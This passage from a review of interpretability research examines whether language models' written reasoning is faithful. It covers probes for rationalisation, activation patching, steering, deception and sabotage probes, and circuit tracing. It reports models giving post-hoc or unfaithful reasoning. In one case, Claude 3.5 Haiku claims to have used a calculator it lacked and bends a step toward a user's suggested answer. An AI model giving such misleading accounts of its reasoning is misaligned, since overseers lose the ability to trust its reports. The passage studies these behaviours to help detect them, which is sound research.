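The two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest scores, although the 8-billion-parameter model had only 81 traces. A classifier using RoBERTa's representation of the text scored 0.502 for Llama and 0.564 for Qwen-2.5, so the activations contain something that this text model does not detect. That something could be rationalisation, or just a difference between two prompts that the text model is too weak to find.

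On hint-induced traces, the probes scored 0.752 for Llama and 0.835 for Qwen (p ≤ .001 for both). The baselines were stronger here because the faithful and post-hoc examples come from different problems. A probe on the question alone scored 0.646 for Llama and 0.664 for Qwen, and the text model scored 0.611 and 0.751. For Qwen, the activation probe therefore scored only 0.084 higher than the text model.

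The result does not depend on one wording of the hint. The researchers replaced the user's tentative suggestion with a note that "the answer key for this problem lists" the answer, and the scores hardly changed (0.731 and 0.824). On a set they built from LogiQA, surface features were less informative (0.547 and 0.607), and the probes scored 0.672 and 0.793.

Llama can solve many of the problems it was counted as failing when it tries again, so some of the "switches" in the hint-induced set must be due to luck. Restricting the set to problems the model failed three times in a row did not lower the probe's score, as it should have if the probe depended on that noise. Cross-validated AUROC on these stricter sets was 0.818 for Llama and 0.837 for Qwen. However, the stricter sets have both cleaner labels and harder problems, and either could make the classes easier to separate.

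The annotated sets are the smallest, and the two models gave opposite patterns:

| Annotated responses | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers: honest or unfaithful | 0.709, p = .01–.03 (144 traces) | 0.616, p = .32 (126 traces) |
| Right answers: faithful or post-hoc | 0.759, p = .19 (163 traces) | 0.701, p = .014 (200 traces) |

These are scores at the best layer. With nested selection, the probe for Llama's wrong answers scored 0.67, and it scored between 0.60 and 0.71 when trained on three domains and tested on the fourth, so it can't be relying entirely on differences in subject matter. Qwen's pattern is weak evidence that the two models encode unfaithfulness differently, because each model has only one significant result and the non-significant ones come from small samples. Only 26 of Llama's right answers and 48 of Qwen's carry the post-hoc label.

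The probe's result on Llama's wrong answers is the most useful for an auditor, because unfaithfulness in those answers is so hard to detect from the text. None of the automatic metrics distinguished honest errors from unfaithful ones detectably better than chance. GPT-4o-mini, prompted to judge faithfulness without seeing the correct answer, had an AUROC of 0.830 on right answers, 0.679 on wrong ones, and 0.599 on Llama's wrong answers. Its scores on Llama's wrong answers had almost no correlation with the probe's (0.05), and averaging the two raised AUROC to 0.699. So the probe detected something that this judge missed, although a stronger judge might have found it in the text.

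### Transfer between the sets

If the three sets contain the same phenomenon, a probe trained on one should work on another. Angdembay and colleagues trained a probe on one set at each layer, tested each probe on another set at the same layer, and averaged the AUROCs over all layers. Averaging avoids the bias from choosing a layer, but the averages can't be used to compare layers.

| Trained on → tested on | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
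|---|---|---|
| Instructed → annotated wrong answers | 0.431 (not significant) | – |
| Instructed → annotated right answers | 0.557 (p = .116) | 0.517 (p = .37) |
| Hint-induced → annotated wrong answers | 0.616 (p = .017) | 0.484 (p = .741) |
| Hint-induced → annotated right answers | 0.555 (p = .108) | 0.425 (p = .930) |
| Annotated wrong → annotated right | 0.522 (p = .46) | 0.574 (p = .15) |
| Annotated right → annotated wrong | 0.529 (p = .56) | 0.546 (p = .19) |

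Probes trained on instructed rationalisations work on that kind of text in seven models, but they failed on the human labels. In Llama they averaged 0.431 on annotated errors, which is below chance but within about one and a half standard errors of it, too close to show that they work in reverse. Angdembay and colleagues conclude that instructed rationalisations may be a poor basis for training or testing detectors. This seems right for detectors of unfaithful errors, but the evidence is weaker for justifications of right answers, because that test set had so few positives.

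Hint-induced probes transferred to Llama's annotated errors. The researchers had specified this test and its Qwen equivalent in advance, and the Llama result remains significant after correction for testing both models (p = .034). The best layer had an AUROC of 0.694 (p = .049 after correction for the choice of layer). When the researchers used only hint-induced traces from problems that Llama had failed three times, the average AUROC was almost as high, at 0.596, but there were only 47 such traces and the result was no longer significant (p = .078).

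The difference between the two constructions is probably not due to which errors happened to be in the test set. The gap between 0.616 and 0.431 is about 2.7 standard errors if the two scores are independent, and more if the probes tend to misrank the same traces. But this calculation ignores chance differences in the training sets. The gap narrowed when the researchers changed the preprocessing, with hint-induced probes scoring 0.56 to 0.57 and instructed ones 0.45.

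Difficulty that is visible in the question does not explain the transfer, even though the hint-induced examples come from problems the model had failed. Angdembay and colleagues trained a probe on the same hint labels but gave it only the question, and it scored 0.413 on the annotated errors, no better than guessing. A text classifier trained on the hint labels also failed (0.476). However, low confidence could still explain the transfer, because a model may also represent doubt about an answer as it processes an unconvincing derivation, and a question-only probe can't detect that.

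The transfer is surprising because hint-induced traces end in right answers, yet probes trained on them worked on wrong answers and not detectably on right ones. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that in both sets, the written reasoning didn't produce the answer that the model would have reached on its own. They acknowledge that this is an interpretation for the annotated errors. It is also uncertain for the hint-induced traces, since Llama could often reach the same answer without the hint on another attempt.

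In Qwen, transfer depended on the source of the hints. Probes trained on its maths hints did not transfer. Probes trained on its LogiQA hints transferred weakly to the annotated errors (0.553, p = .046), whereas Llama's LogiQA probes failed (0.429 on annotated errors from the same domain). These tests were exploratory, and the Qwen p-value is not corrected for the several sets tried. If the Qwen result holds up, the model does represent something about unfaithful errors, and the earlier probe missed it for lack of data. But no single source of hints worked in both models, so a detector trained on hints would have to be checked against human labels for each new model.

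On the human-labelled data, neither model's probes transferred between wrong and right answers. Angdembay and colleagues think this is most likely because unfaithful errors and post-hoc justifications are different phenomena that the models encode along different directions. But the test had little power, since two of the four probes were not significant even on their own data, including the one meant to separate Llama's 26 post-hoc answers from the faithful ones.

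### Shared directions, steering and an attempt at interpretation

Instructed and hint-induced probes also worked moderately well on each other's traces, with an average AUROC of 0.61 to 0.63. Angdembay and colleagues then compared the sets' directions, each defined as the difference between class means. The instructed and hint-induced directions had an average cosine similarity of +0.63 (p = .001), so the two constructions have a lot in common. The instructed direction pointed partly away from the direction for annotated errors (−0.32), while the hint-induced direction was nearly at right angles to it (−0.11, not significant).

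It may seem odd that hint-induced probes could work on annotated errors without any similarity between the class means. The reason is that a logistic probe adjusts for how much the activations vary. If both classes are normally distributed with covariance $\Sigma$, its weights are roughly

$$w \approx \Sigma^{-1} d_s, \qquad d_s = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

where $d_s$ is the difference between the class means in the training set. If $d_t$ is the same difference in the test set, the probe transfers when $d_s^\top \Sigma^{-1} d_t$ is positive, while the sign of the cosine depends on $d_s^\top d_t$.

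A two-dimensional example shows how a probe can transfer well even when the cosine is negative. Suppose the first dimension has variance 9 and the second has variance 1, with $d_s = (3, 1)$ and $d_t = (-1, 2)$. The cosine between $d_s$ and $d_t$ is −0.14. The logistic probe's weights are $(1/3, 1)$, so it relies mainly on the lower-variance second dimension, and its AUROC on the test set is about 0.80. Using $d_s$ itself as the probe would give 0.47. Angdembay and colleagues think that, similarly, the strongest difference the two constructions share in Llama does not carry over to the human labels, and that transfer depends on weaker components with less variance.

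They also tried steering. They took the mean difference between unfaithful and honest errors at the best layer for that comparison, added it to Llama's activations at the point where the model gives its answer, and counted how often the answer changed in 51 held-out responses. A random direction of the same length served as the control:

| Strength (standard deviations) | Unfaithful direction | Random direction |
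|---|---|---|
| −6 | 16% | 20% |
| −2 | 4% | 6% |
| +2 | 4% | 4% |
| +4 | 16% | 6% |
| +6 | 22% | 8% |

At the largest positive strength, steering along the direction changed about 11 answers, compared with about 4 for the random vector. At +4 the counts were about 8 and 3, but at +2 there was no difference, and at negative strengths the random vector changed slightly more answers. The researchers describe this as weak evidence. Even a strong effect would have shown only that the direction influences which option the model picks, because they didn't test whether steering made the reasoning more or less faithful. They also steered at only one layer, so the experiment can't support the late peak.

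Finally, they tried to find out what the transferable direction represents by using sparse autoencoders. These networks rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features, many of which people can interpret. The existing autoencoders they used, trained on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, reproduced at most 49% of the variance in the activations, even with four times as many features. That was too little to break the direction down reliably. The base model has not been trained to hold conversations, so its autoencoders may be a bad match for activations at the end of a chat turn. What the hint-induced and annotated sets have in common therefore remains unknown.

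### Text the model would not have written

The three sets also differ in how naturally the text follows from the context the probe sees. Text is "on-policy" if the model itself would produce it in that context, and "off-policy" otherwise. Angdembay and colleagues connect their transfer results to a 2025 paper by Kirch and colleagues, *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*. They report that Kirch and colleagues found that probes do worse after training on off-policy text or on a different distribution, and predicted that current deception probes may fail when they monitor a model's own output.

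The instructed set is open to this problem even though the same model wrote all of it. The researchers remove the instruction before recording the activations, so the model processes a polished argument for a known answer as if it were a reply to the question alone, as the faithful examples are. A probe could therefore separate the two by how predictable the text is to the model, without detecting rationalisation. Hint-induced text should be less affected, because the model often reaches the same answer without the hint, and because each model in the annotated set wrote all its responses under the same kind of prompt.

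This could explain why instructed probes failed on the human labels, and partly explain why the two constructed sets were similar, but Angdembay and colleagues didn't test it. One test would be to choose faithful and post-hoc texts to which the model assigns equal probability given only the question, then check whether the probe still separates them.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) deals with the same shortcut when training lie detectors. Its training set has 163,016 transcripts, almost none written by the models it probes. In the parts where a model did write its own lies, the researchers added off-policy examples so that the probe couldn't rely on authorship. The paper reports that these probes detect sabotage effectively, so off-policy text need not make a probe ineffective if it appears in both classes and comes from many sources.

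Angdembay and colleagues also compressed every model's weights to 4 bits to fit it on two consumer graphics cards. The compressed models wrote the instructed and hint-induced traces and later reread them, but the annotated responses came from FaithCoT-Bench. If Shen and colleagues generated those responses with uncompressed models, the annotated set is slightly off-policy, unlike the other two. This mismatch would affect both honest and unfaithful errors, so it can't easily create the signal within the annotated set, but it might weaken transfer into that set or shift the best layer.

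Research on deception suggests that instructed examples can work better than they did here. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B a fact and a question about it, and either told the model to deceive or described a situation in which it had an incentive to. Probes trained on instructed deception had an AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous deception, and probes trained on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception. The directions for the two kinds of deception had cosine similarities of 0.44 to 0.52. Luikham reports that these probes worked best at layer 35 of 80, with no sign that instructed deception peaked earlier.

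The comparison with rationalisation is loose. In both of Luikham's settings, the prompt contains the fact that the model hides or misstates, so a response that omits or contradicts that fact looks much the same whether or not it was instructed. An instructed justification of a right answer and an unfaithful error share no such feature. Even in Luikham's experiment, probes transferred poorly when they had to make the finer distinction between fabrication, omission and honesty. Those trained on instructed responses identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, though they classified nearly all honest responses correctly.

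## Activation patching and the layers through which written reasoning acts

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information that a probe finds. Researchers copy an activation from one run of the model into another and measure how the output changes. The model itself produced the copied activation, whereas the steering experiments on pre-committed answers and unmentioned hints added a direction that their researchers had constructed.

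### How a patch works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the residual stream at layer 17 carries something from the written reasoning that helps the model answer. The steps are:

1. Run the model on the question with its reasoning, and store the residual stream at every layer and token. This is the source run.
2. Run the model on the same question without the reasoning. This is the target run.
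3. Repeat the target run, but at one chosen token, replace the vector at layer 17 with a stored vector from layer 17 of the source run.
4. Let the model recompute everything that depends on the replaced vector, which means the layers above 17 at that token and at all later tokens.
5. Compare the output with those of the first two runs.

Repeating this at every layer gives a depth profile. To make the results comparable between questions, researchers usually report what share of the difference between the two runs the patch restores. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, calculate this from the margin $m$, the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit of any other token. (Logits are the scores that the model converts into probabilities.) The normalised recovery is

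$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{target}}}{m_{\text{source}} - m_{\text{target}}}$$

Here is an example with invented logits:

| Run | Correct answer | Best alternative | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source (with reasoning) | 9 | 5 | +4 |
| Target (without reasoning) | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| Target, patched at layer 17 | 5 | 4 | +1 |

The recovery is $(1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.5$, so the patch restores half of the difference. Some researchers use only the correct answer's logit, which would give $(5 - 4)/(9 - 4) = 0.2$ because it ignores the fall in the alternative's logit. The margin is safer because adding the same amount to every logit in a run changes neither the probabilities nor the margin, but would change a recovery based on one logit.

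The vector patched at layer 17 also includes the output of earlier layers, so a recovery of 0.5 there doesn't mean that layer 17 itself produced half of the effect. To isolate a smaller part of the computation, a researcher can patch the output of a single attention head or MLP, or trace the connections between components with an attribution graph.

### Restoring and disrupting an answer

The example above restores an answer by copying activations from a run with reasoning into a run without it. If this works, the activation is sufficient to produce the answer in that context. A researcher can also disrupt an answer by copying activations in the other direction, which tests whether the run with reasoning needs them. The two tests can disagree when the model has several components that do similar work. With two attention heads, for example:

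| | Restore one head | Disrupt one head |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | The answer appears | Nothing changes |
| The answer needs both heads | Nothing changes | The answer disappears |

A failed patch at one place is therefore weak evidence that the place doesn't matter.

Dura and colleagues found this problem in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 32 arithmetic word problems. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from the reasoning run into the direct-answer run, at the point where the latter was about to answer. No single head had a meaningful effect. When they copied a selected group of heads together, the average distance between the patched run's next-word probabilities and those of the reasoning run fell from 0.387 to 0.242, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 0.693.

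They also ran two controls. Activations from the reasoning on a different problem still helped, but less, so part of what the heads carry must be general, such as a tendency to give a certain kind of answer, rather than the numbers in the problem. Random activations didn't produce the improvement. The comparison is fair because in both cases the researchers chose the heads that had worked best on the same problem.

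Middle layers supplied 70% to 76% of the selected heads, and layer 14 appeared most often. But layer 14 was also the most common choice in the random control, so it may simply be a layer where any disturbance has a large effect. Switching off the selected heads reduced accuracy with reasoning from 21 of 32 problems to none, while switching off an equal number of random heads reduced it to 12. Switching off one of the groups that had responded most to random activations reduced it to 4, so much of the damage may also come from losing heads that are sensitive to any change.

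### Removing the reasoning one layer at a time

Dura and colleagues note that Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria had already used patching to evaluate the faithfulness of explanations in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024). In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) used patching to score each layer. They gave a model a question, some reasoning and the answer, and measured the answer's log-probability. Then they replaced the activations at all the reasoning tokens with activations from the same positions in a prompt without reasoning. The resulting fall in log-probability is $\Delta_{\text{cot}}$. For the control, $\Delta_{\text{ctrl}}$, they patched the same number of randomly chosen tokens outside the reasoning. Each value is set to zero if the log-probability rises.

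Their CoT Mediation Index (CMI) at layer $\ell$ is

$$\mathrm{CMI}_\ell = \frac{\max\left(0,\ \Delta_{\text{cot},\ell} - \Delta_{\text{ctrl},\ell}\right)}{\max\left(\Delta_{\text{cot},\ell} + \Delta_{\text{ctrl},\ell},\ 0.001\right)}$$

and it is set to 0 if the two drops add up to less than 0.0001. If patching the reasoning lowers the log-probability by 0.6 and the control lowers it by 0.2, the CMI is 0.5. Drops of 0.006 and 0.002 would also give 0.5. The index therefore measures how specific the effect is to the reasoning tokens, not how much the reasoning matters.

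They tested 11 models on 20 prompts from StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several facts. A layer counts as active if its average CMI is above zero:

| Model | Layers | Active layers (numbered from 0) | Mean CMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-mini-MoE-instruct | 32 | All | 0.1230 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 32 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 10, 12, 14–16, 21–31 | 0.0820 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 0–8, 26, 27 | 0.0555 |
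| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 36 | 2–6, 8–14, 25–29, 33–35 | 0.0452 |
| DialoGPT-large | 36 | 0–2 | 0.0137 |
| phi-2 | 32 | 29–31 | 0.0107 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 32 | 29–31 | 0.0107 |
| phi-1_5 | 24 | 21, 22 | 0.0092 |
| phi-4 | 40 | 3–5, 38 | 0.0065 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 33 | 0.0014 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | None | 0.0000 |

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that written reasoning usually acts through narrow "reasoning windows", and that some models bypass it almost entirely. They also suggest that training a model to reason makes it depend more on the text, because Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored much higher than phi-4, which is nearly four times as large. The identical rows for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are probably a copying error. The threshold for calling a layer active is also low, since negative differences count as zero and one prompt with a positive value is enough.

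Several results near zero come from prompts that don't test rationalisation. The prompts for ten TruthfulQA questions contained only the sentence "Let's think step by step", with no reasoning after it to bypass, yet the paper describes the highest CMI for any answer, 0.009, as near-total bypass. On 20 maths problems from GSM8K, DialoGPT-large, an older conversational model, scored from 0 to 0.868. The paper describes the five scores of exactly 0 as consistent with post-hoc rationalisation, but the reasoning came from the dataset, as it did for StrategyQA, so the model at most disregarded it rather than rationalising an answer.

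Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn that a low CMI at one layer doesn't prove a bypass. If attention has already copied the useful information from the reasoning to later tokens, changing the reasoning tokens at a higher layer won't affect the answer.

This also makes some of the late windows hard to explain. A patch at an early layer removes the reasoning from all the layers above it, so it should usually do more damage than a patch near the top. DialoGPT-large fits this pattern, but phi-2 was active only in its last three layers. The paper patches each layer's output, and no attention layer comes after layer 31 in phi-2, so changing the reasoning tokens there can't affect a later answer token. Yet five other models in the table also have an active top layer. This may be because the code patches the last few tokens when it fails to find the reasoning in a prompt, and these may include the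 ones that predict the answer.

The control is also weak. Both prompts begin with the same question, so the activations at the question tokens are identical in both runs and swapping them has no effect. Only the few tokens after the reasoning can contribute to the control drop. For these reasons, the windows are poor evidence about where reasoning acts.

### A patch that recovered the answer at every layer

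Simple checks of this kind can reveal errors in patching code that would otherwise look like findings. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) describes such a case from an experiment on factual answers without chain of thought. Each model processed 300 questions twice, once followed by a correct one-word answer and once by an incorrect one. One question asks whether a patient on warfarin should take aspirin or acetaminophen for a headache. Marín copied activations from the correct run into the incorrect run, one layer at a time.

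In StableLM-2 1.6B, recovery was about 1 or higher at every layer and averaged 1.38 on one category of questions. Marín traced this to the way the code numbered the layers. StableLM-2 stores its layers in a different structure from the other models, so the code inserted activations from near the end of the network wherever the patch was supposed to go. Marín excluded the model and reported that no single layer recovered the correct answer in LLaMA-2 13B or Mistral 7B.

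The remaining results may also contain an error. The paper describes two prompts that differ only in their last token. Replacing the whole vector at that token gives the later layers the same input as in the correct run, so recovery should be exactly 1 at every layer, including the first. Replacing vectors at earlier tokens, which are the same in both runs, should give a recovery of exactly 0. The result for LLaMA-2 13B, an average near 0 with a standard deviation of almost 1, fits neither case. An average recovery of 1.38 at the first layer is also a sign of a fault, although high recovery there is not by itself a problem in this design.

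Two quick tests would catch many such faults. Copying a run's activations back into the same run should change nothing. If the two prompts have equal length, copying the activations of every token at one layer should reproduce the source run exactly.

### Moving reasoning into a direct answer

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, ran a much larger experiment in the restoring direction, using all 1,319 GSM8K test problems with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The model reasoned step by step in the source run and was asked for only the final number in the target run. For each reasoning token, they copied its activation at one layer to the same layer at the last token of the target prompt, then let the model continue.

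Llama answered 84.6% of the problems correctly with reasoning and 8.7% without it. At least one patch produced the right answer for 99.5% of the problems, including most of those the model's own reasoning had got wrong. The researchers conclude that the reasoning activations often contain enough information to solve the problem even when the written reasoning fails.

The 99.5% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because it counts a problem as recovered if any one of thousands of patches works. A chain of 200 tokens gives about 3,200 patches in Llama. If each had an independent 0.2% chance of producing the right number, at least one would succeed 99.8% of the time. The average success rate of individual patches is more informative:

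| Layers | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 19.6% | 24.9% |
| Middle | 31.4% | 27.9% |
| Late | 30.0% | 33.8% |
| Best single layer | 32.7% (layer 17) | 35.3% (layer 28, the last) |

Patches from verbs worked most often (42% in Llama and 47% in Qwen), followed by those from entities such as "Janet" or "ducks". Those from numbers used in a calculation worked only 12% to 13% of the time. Tokens from the first quarter of the reasoning were more useful than later ones, which is surprising if the patches carry the solution, because the answer usually comes later in a derivation.

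A simpler explanation is that many patches make the model start reasoning despite the instruction to give only a number. Patched Llama was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote out full reasoning, but only 10.8% when it gave just a final answer, barely better than without a patch. The best single combination of early token and layer recovered 80% of the problems when the model had enough room to write, close to its normal accuracy with reasoning. The best combination from later in the chain recovered no more than 24%.

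The result for Qwen's last layer supports this explanation. No layers remain to process the patched vector, so the patch can only determine the first word that the model writes. The unpatched model then continues from that word. A researcher would therefore get the same success rate, Qwen's highest, by forcing the first word and leaving the activations alone. The published examples from Llama suggest that something similar happens at earlier layers. The answer begins with the patched word, such as "find" or "splitting", in all five examples with a patch at layer 13 or above and in none of the five with a patch at layer 11 or below.

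Mehrafarin and colleagues tested whether any disturbance would have the same effect. On 100 problems, they replaced the vectors behind the successful patches with random ones of the same length, and 20.7% of those patches still worked. The vector's content clearly matters, but this control can't show whether the vector carries a stored solution or only prompts the model to reason, because a random vector is unlikely to produce a word that starts a derivation. Patching in vectors from the reasoning on a different problem could distinguish these, as could forcing only the first word.

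There is some sign that answers are stored late in the reasoning. Among responses that gave only a final answer, 15.3% were correct when the patch came from the last quarter of the chain, compared with 9.1% for the first quarter. When the researchers limited the response to fewer than 25 tokens, patches from the last quarter also recovered the most problems, but only after searching at least 50 combinations of token and layer. It isn't surprising that these late tokens contain the answer, since they often come after it or just before it.

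The experiment shows that activations from Llama's middle layers upwards can redirect what the model writes. It doesn't show that the solution to the problem is located in those layers, and the difference between the middle and late layers is small.

### A decision made at mid-depth

Patching and related interventions can also test whether something in the prompt determines the answer while the model appears to weigh the options. In *Faithful to the Persona, Unfaithful to the Decision*, Petrova and Burden study models that recommend harmful products after a system prompt instructs them to maximise profit. The models weigh safety against profit in their written reasoning, but often conclude in favour of profit.

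One study traces the decision in Gemma-3-12B to a direction in the residual stream at layer 19 of 48. This direction represents the persona that the prompt sets up, and three independent ways of constructing the direction agreed. The study reports that the persona alone produces most of the answer, and that the same mechanism appears in four other models with 12 to 14 billion parameters. A logit lens also showed the prompt's bias roughly doubling in strength at the position where the model answers.

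Petrova and Burden interpret the reasoning as an expression of the persona that does not redirect the decision. However, in their own results, swapping the content of the reasoning changed outcomes about two-thirds as much as swapping the system prompt did, so the text has a considerable effect. This is compatible with their account if the reasoning reinforces the persona's priorities by repeating them. Their summary omits sample sizes and results for neighbouring layers, so the layer 19 result is better evidence for a mid-depth effect than for an exact location.

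### Depth in the text

Other work uses similar terms for depth in the written text. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, report a "reasoning horizon" at 70% to 85% of the chain, beyond which further reasoning has little or negative effect on the answer. This horizon is measured in written steps, so it gives no information about any particular layer.

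Their main method changes the text and leaves the activations alone. They put an error into step $k$, delete all the steps after it, and measure how far the margin of the correct answer falls:

$$\mathrm{NLDD} = 100 \times \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{|m_{\text{clean}}|}$$

Here the researchers first divided each model's margins by a constant specific to that model, so that models with different logit ranges could be compared. The horizon is the step, after the first, where an error has the largest average effect. They tested DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on about 100 problems per task.

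On GSM8K, errors in the reasoning removed about 96% of the margin in both Llama and DeepSeek. On PrOntoQA, a set of logical deductions about invented creatures, they removed 84% in DeepSeek and 21% in Llama, according to the paper's tables (its text swaps the two figures). In Gemma, the PrOntoQA margin grew by 52% when the reasoning contained an error, although the model got 99% of these problems right. Ye and colleagues take this as evidence that Gemma's reasoning is a post-hoc rationalisation.

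The horizon is less regular than the headline range suggests. In Llama it falls at step 6 of 8 on GSM8K, step 11 of 12 on a bracket-matching task, and step 16 of 16 on PrOntoQA. On PrOntoQA no steps remain after the horizon, so the influence of later steps can't decay. Deleting the later steps also makes the planted error always the last thing before the answer. An error near the end of an arithmetic problem may change the final number, which the model can then copy. The position of the peak may therefore reflect where the answer appears in the text.

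### When an intervention changes the mechanism

Planting an error may also change how the model processes the text. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, looked for this in GPT-OSS-20B, using the addition of two three-digit numbers. They wrote 256 chains of thought in a fixed format. For 111 + 435, the chain adds 400, then 30, then 5, and ends by stating the sum.

The researchers first changed one digit in a step and checked the result the model wrote next. If 511 + 30 is changed to 611 + 30, a model that relies on the text should write 641. On average across the steps, the model followed the changed digit only 39% of the time. Even when it just had to copy the final sum from the previous line, it gave the changed number about half the time and the original number otherwise.

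When the model could continue freely, it usually pointed out the error that the researchers had introduced. In a sample of 60 continuations, it corrected the error openly in 73% and carried it through to a wrong answer in 3%. In 10% it added an odd extra step that led back to the right answer, and in 13% it gave the right answer without acknowledging the conflict. An LLM judge found a similar pattern across all 3,072 continuations. The odd extra steps and unacknowledged corrections look like rationalisation, but because they followed an introduced error, they don't show that the original, error-free reasoning was a rationalisation.

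Kang and colleagues then made the same kind of change inside the network, one layer at a time, at the second addition step. Patches at layers 5 to 19 mostly led the model to write the changed result. With patches at lower or higher layers, the model mostly still wrote the original result. Some other steps showed the same pattern, though usually less clearly.

The effect is weak above layer 19 probably because attention has already passed the number on to the position where the model writes the result. Kang and colleagues propose that the effect is weak below layer 5 because early layers check the text for inconsistencies, so the model can still detect the mismatch after an early patch and draw the correct value from elsewhere. A patch in the middle layers would come too late for this. If so, the model may use the reasoning step in an ordinary run but stop using it once a researcher changes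 it.

They tested this by recording which tokens the model attends to in 20 other addition problems with no errors, then forcing the same attention pattern on runs that contained a changed digit. This should stop the model from shifting attention away from the changed number. As a control, they used attention patterns from 20 runs with a changed digit. They report that freezing attention, like patching at a different layer, can shift the model onto a different causal pathway.

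The middle-layer patch may work better because it transfers more of the calculation, rather than because the model checks for errors. A vector copied at layer 10 contains the changed digit and whatever the source run had already combined with it, such as the partial sum, while a vector copied at layer 2 contains little more than the digit. Copying vectors from source runs that share the digit but differ in their other numbers would help separate the two explanations. In either case, a weak effect in the early layers doesn't show that the model ignores the written number when nobody has changed it.

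## Circuits traced from the prompt to the answer

Circuit tracing tries to recover the whole route from the prompt to the next word, whereas activation patching tests one place in the network at a time. A traced route shows which parts of the prompt activated which internal concepts, at which layers and token positions, and how those concepts led to the next word. The route matters because *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) defines faithfulness by it. In faithful reasoning, the prompt influences the answer through the chain of thought, while in unfaithful reasoning it can also influence the answer directly. A probe that scores well at layer 17 could be reading information that travels by either route.

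### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, represent the computation behind a single output token as an attribution graph. They can't simply use the model's own neurons as the units, because a typical neuron takes part in several unrelated functions. The procedure is:

1. Train a transcoder, a network that imitates the model's MLPs with a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.
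2. Substitute the transcoder for the MLPs. The result is the replacement model.
3. Run the original model on the prompt, and copy its attention patterns and normalisation factors into the replacement model as constants. Then add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original. On this prompt, the two models now give identical outputs.
4. Make a node for every active feature, prompt token, error term and likely next token. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight $A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the combined strength of the direct linear connections between them.
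5. Remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output, and group the remaining features by meaning.
6. Suppress a group of features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

The error terms are the part of the computation that the graph doesn't explain. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, a transcoder with 30 million features had a reconstruction error of 21.7%. The sparse autoencoders that Angdembay and colleagues tried on Llama left more than half of the variance unexplained. An error node has outputs but no inputs, so researchers can't trace a path back past it.

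Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph also can't show why the model attended to a token, only that information moved from that token to another. Ameisen and colleagues graphed a model's answer to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph led from the answer "B" back to a feature at option B, but did not show how the model knew that 1945 was correct. Many of the hint experiments also use multiple-choice questions, so graphs of those answers could easily miss the step that determined the answer.

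### An intermediate step that fits the user's answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced three pieces of reasoning by Claude 3.5 Haiku. One problem required the square root of 0.64, which the model can calculate. The other two required the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. In one, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one. In the other, the user said they had worked out by hand that the answer was 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model gave the cosine as 0.8, which leads to 4.

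| Problem | What the text presents | What the graph contains |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of 0.64 | A calculation | The square root of 64, which is 8 |
| Cosine, no suggested answer | The result from a calculator | No sign of a calculation |
| Cosine, suggested answer of 4 | A calculated cosine | The suggested 4, divided by the 5 of the next step |

The cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.755, so 0.8 looks like the right value rounded, and someone who checked the step might well accept it.

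Lindsey and colleagues tested the third graph by suppressing its features in the original model. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the response away from 0.8. Suppressing those for "4 / 5 → 0.8" or for saying "8" made a response beginning with 8 less likely. When they varied the user's suggestion, the reasoning in the cosine problem consistently ended at the suggested number, but in the square-root problem the model always calculated 8 and reached the correct answer, despite some second-guessing.

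The guess is the least certain of the three cases because the evidence for it is that no calculation appears in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have computed something they couldn't see. For example, it might favour certain digits because cosines are most often close to 1 or −1. They also can't explain why the model attended to the user's suggestion in the third case.

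That case doesn't fit the idea of a shortcut very well. The researchers traced the 0.8 in the middle of the reasoning, and the final answer may follow from multiplying it by 5. If so, the user's suggestion reached the answer through the written text, which is the route that Jia and colleagues associate with faithful reasoning. The text is misleading because it presents 0.8 as a calculated cosine. Researchers who edited the 0.8 might find that the answer depends on it, and so miss the problem.

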